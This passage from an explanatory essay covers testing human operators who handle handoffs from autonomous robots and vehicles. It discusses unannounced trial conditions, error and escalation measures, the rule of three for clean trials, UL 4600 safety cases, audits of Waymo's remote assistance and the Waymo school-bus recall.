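| **Ordinary operators** | Draw names at random from every shift, including new staff | Nights go much worse than days |
| **Unannounced exceptions** | Put a drip stand across a corridor during a normal shift | The robot doesn't call, or nobody notices that it has |
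| **Realistic distractions** | Have a ward telephone about a late delivery just before the request | The operator answers without studying the video |
| **Simultaneous alarms** | Disconnect one sensor and let every resulting alert sound | The operator deals with a consequence and misses the cause |
| **Degraded link** | Freeze the video halfway through a request | The operator answers from an old picture |
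| **Surge** | Simulate a fire alarm with every robot running and one lift out of order | An urgent request waits behind trivial ones |
| **Return of control** | Roll the robot ten metres along the corridor before the engineer hands it back | The robot sets off as if it were still in its old position |

The operators should agree to the programme and know that tests happen, but not when. The hospital can stage the drip stand test on a real ward if a tester with a stop button stands beside the robot, out of sight of its cameras. It should run the fire alarm test in a simulator, because a real robot could block the door to a crowded stairwell. Once the operators can handle each condition separately, the team should combine some of them, because a real fire would bring the surge, the distractions and probably the bad link at the same time.

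The team needs at least five measures. The first is missed requests, which should include exceptional conditions in which the robot never asked for help. The second is wrong answers. The team must know the right answer beforehand, and should count answers that wrongly release the robot separately from those that wrongly hold it, because a wrong release can injure someone while a wrong hold mostly wastes time.

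Time to competent control is harder to define. For a route choice, timing might stop when the operator gives an answer that needs no correction. For a remote driver, it might stop once the vehicle has stayed in its lane at a safe speed for ten seconds. The first correct action is a poor end point, because an operator can take it and still not have control. The Ethiopian crew apparently cut off the motor and still struggled to control the aircraft. The team should report the slowest responses as well as the average, and include the operators who never gained control.

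The fourth measure is escalation, which covers whether operators called someone better placed when they needed to and how often they called without a reason. An operator who escalates everything will never give a wrong answer, so the team has to read the two figures together. The last measure is harm, meaning what the robot hit, blocked or spoiled, or would have if the tester had not stopped it. If an operator chooses a dangerous route and the robot rejects it, the choice counts as a wrong answer but not as harm.

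### How many clean trials are enough

If the operators handle every trial correctly, the usual formula for a margin of error gives zero, which wrongly implies that the team has proved the handoff never fails.

A better approach starts from the chance of a clean run. If each handoff fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

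(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call this approximation by its common name, the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, a team can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. To claim a rate below 0.1 per cent, it needs about 3,000 such trials.

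A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the team would then need about 475 trials to support the 1 per cent claim. It can't let the operator repeat the failed trial and then report 300 trials without a failure. If the team changes the display to remove the cause of the failure, it has to restart the count because it is testing a new system.

O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* says the rule of three requires trials to be independent and to have the same probability of failure. Rehearsed exercises break both conditions. Suppose 30 operators each do the same blocked-corridor exercise 100 times, and one in ten would get it wrong the first time but nobody would after that. About three fail at the first attempt. If the team discards first attempts as familiarisation, it records 2,970 clean trials and claims a failure rate of about 0.1 per cent. But an operator who meets the blocked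 corridor for the first time on a night shift still has a 10 per cent chance of getting it wrong. Only the 30 first attempts are evidence about that operator, and even if all 30 had succeeded, the rule would have given an upper bound of about 10 per cent.

Operators' results depend on whether they expect the exercise, as well as on whether they have done it before. An operator who knows that a failure is coming has already put down the telephone and started to look for it, so the trial leaves out the stage where many handoffs go wrong. Repeating an unrealistic trial does not make it realistic. Even if 3,000 pilots had coped with Boeing's simulation, the result would have applied only to a stabiliser that moved in an otherwise quiet cockpit.

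The company also has to spread the trials over the conditions it wants to make a claim about. If it runs 3,000 trials without a failure, divided equally among ten conditions, the 300 trials in each condition support a claim that the failure rate there is below 1 per cent. The full 3,000 support a claim of below 0.1 per cent, but only for the average across the ten conditions.

Short questions are quick enough to test at this scale. The remote assistance company inserted 80 recordings a year among the real requests sent to each of its 50 assistants, which gives 4,000 trials a year. If every recording showed a different scene and nobody answered wrongly, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.075 per cent. The trials would still not be fully independent, because the assistants share the same training and screen layout, and one ambiguous label could mislead many of them.

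If each of the 50 assistants faces one unannounced long emergency a month in a simulator, the company gets 600 trials a year and needs five years to reach 3,000. It will have changed the software several times by then, which is one more reason to rely on the fallback in long emergencies.

### From test results to an acceptable risk

Engineers write a safety case to argue that a system is safe enough to use, because a failure rate doesn't settle that question. The best-known standard for safety cases in this field is UL 4600, issued in April 2020 by the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories. It defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of the consultancy Edge Case Research, divide a safety case into claims (what "safe" means), arguments (why the developer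 thinks the system is safe) and evidence (the data).

Suppose the hospital claims that wrong route choices will cause no more than one collision a year with a person or ward equipment. It expects 20,000 requests a year. The argument is that a collision takes two failures: the operator must send the robot into an unsafe gap, and the robot must then fail to stop. If the hospital has 300 clean trials of each, it can assume a rate of up to 1 per cent for both, and

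20,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 2 collisions a year.

The evidence doesn't support the claim. With 3,000 clean trials of the operators, the figure would fall to 0.2 a year, and the evidence would then support it. Each bound has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so confidence in their product is at least 90 per cent, not 95. The hospital must also test the robot's braking in gaps that operators have wrongly judged to be safe. The robot may miss a drip line that is too thin for the operator to notice, so a rate measured with cardboard boxes would make the product look far too good.

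The hospital could also have made its argument hold by claiming no more than two collisions a year. Under UL 4600, a system is safe if its remaining risk meets the safety case's own definition of acceptable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that this gives whoever writes the case latitude. The standard leaves others to decide what risk society should accept, so anyone judging a safety case has to examine the claim as well as the reasoning behind it.

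The safety standard UL 4600 assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision. According to the scope published by UL (2023), a developer must identify what people contribute to safety, such as inspecting the vehicle or correctly interpreting its signals. The standard does not cover how to make sure that people do these tasks well.

UL gives the example of a vehicle designed to warn its driver ten seconds before a handoff. The standard applies if the vehicle hands over after eight seconds, or if a defect disables the brake pedal when the driver takes over. It does not cover whether ten seconds is enough or whether the driver is alert, so a car that always allowed the full ten seconds could satisfy the standard on this point even if many of its drivers needed fifteen. For remote driving, the standard likewise covers the vehicle's response to commands but not whether remote driving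 is safe as a whole.

Two parts of the standard do help with handoffs. First, a developer who excludes a condition from the operational design domain still has to argue that the exclusion is safe. For example, the developer might argue that unforecast snow will be rare enough for an occasional stop in a traffic lane to be acceptable. Second, a developer can take credit for operators' training only to the extent that the qualification provides objective evidence of their abilities, which results from unannounced tests might do but a certificate of attendance would not.

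### What an audit can check

TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo's remote assistance was one of two that Waymo (2025) announced in November, after several months of work. In the other, of the company's safety case programme, the auditors reviewed policy documents and interviewed staff to check that they applied the policies consistently. For remote assistance, they also spent several days watching operations on site. The remote assistance programme satisfied a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group.

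An audit of this kind can find serious faults. An auditor at the border patrol's drone station in Arizona might well have noticed that the instructor was in another building, or that the crew kept restarting a console without finding out why it froze. But people can follow a procedure and still give wrong answers. Waymo's announcement contains no error rates, response times or results from tests of its agents, so it doesn't show how often they misjudge a scene. This omission matters more because Waymo and its competitors have not disclosed how often their operators intervene.

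The standard for judging a handoff is also disputed. According to the AVSC document, remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions" such as driving. Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, calls such conclusions simply false. He argues that deciding whether a traffic light is red is part of driving, and that the car requests help only when its own classification is too uncertain. The only reason to request an answer is that it might change the car's behavior, and when it does, the person plays a part in the car's safety.

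Waymo could test its assurance that its cars ignore dangerous advice by replaying 300 scenes in simulation, giving the car a wrong answer in each, and counting how often the car acts on it. If the car never does, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent for similar scenes. If it often does, Waymo should include its remote agents' error rate in the safety case.

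### Watching the handoff after release

Every safety case depends on assumptions about the number of requests, the mix of conditions and the operators' error rate, which can stop being true after release. UL 4600 therefore includes safety performance indicators, measurements from the field that show whether the assumptions still hold. The hospital assumed 20,000 requests a year. If it gets 60,000, it should expect three times as many collisions, even if robots and operators perform as they did in the tests.

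A company can also check a sample of real answers afterwards. The 50 remote assistants handle four million requests a year. If reviewers pick 3,000 at random and find no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 0.1 per cent, which could still mean up to 4,000 wrong answers a year. A random sample will almost never include a rare condition such as the jammed stop arm, so the company should review all 40 of those requests. Even if all 40 answers were correct, the error rate for that condition could still be as high as about 7.5 per cent.

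Waymo's problems with school buses show how much depends on what happens after a fix. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. Waymo explained in its recall filing that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus might move again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded its stop arm. The company had finished updating the software on 17 November. Its chief safety officer told KSAT, in *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), that the company believed its performance in this area was now "better than human drivers".

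By 1 December, the Austin school district had counted 20 citations, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). More followed, including the January case in which a remote agent gave the wrong answer. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query because most of the incidents reported in its investigation had happened after the remedy date. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and is meant to assess whether the remedy was adequate and identify what caused the later incidents.

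NHTSA has raised a query but has not concluded that the remedy failed. The Straits Times reported Waymo's reply that it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

Both statements can be true, and neither gives a failure rate. The update could have helped even if most incidents came after it. To use invented figures, if there had been 20 incidents in the three months before the update and 30 in the year after, 60 per cent would have come after it, although the monthly rate had fallen from 6.7 to 2.5. The real incidents after the update show that it did not end the problem.

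As for Waymo's reply, a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the authorities act on it. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. To show that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation, checked by a method that would detect one.
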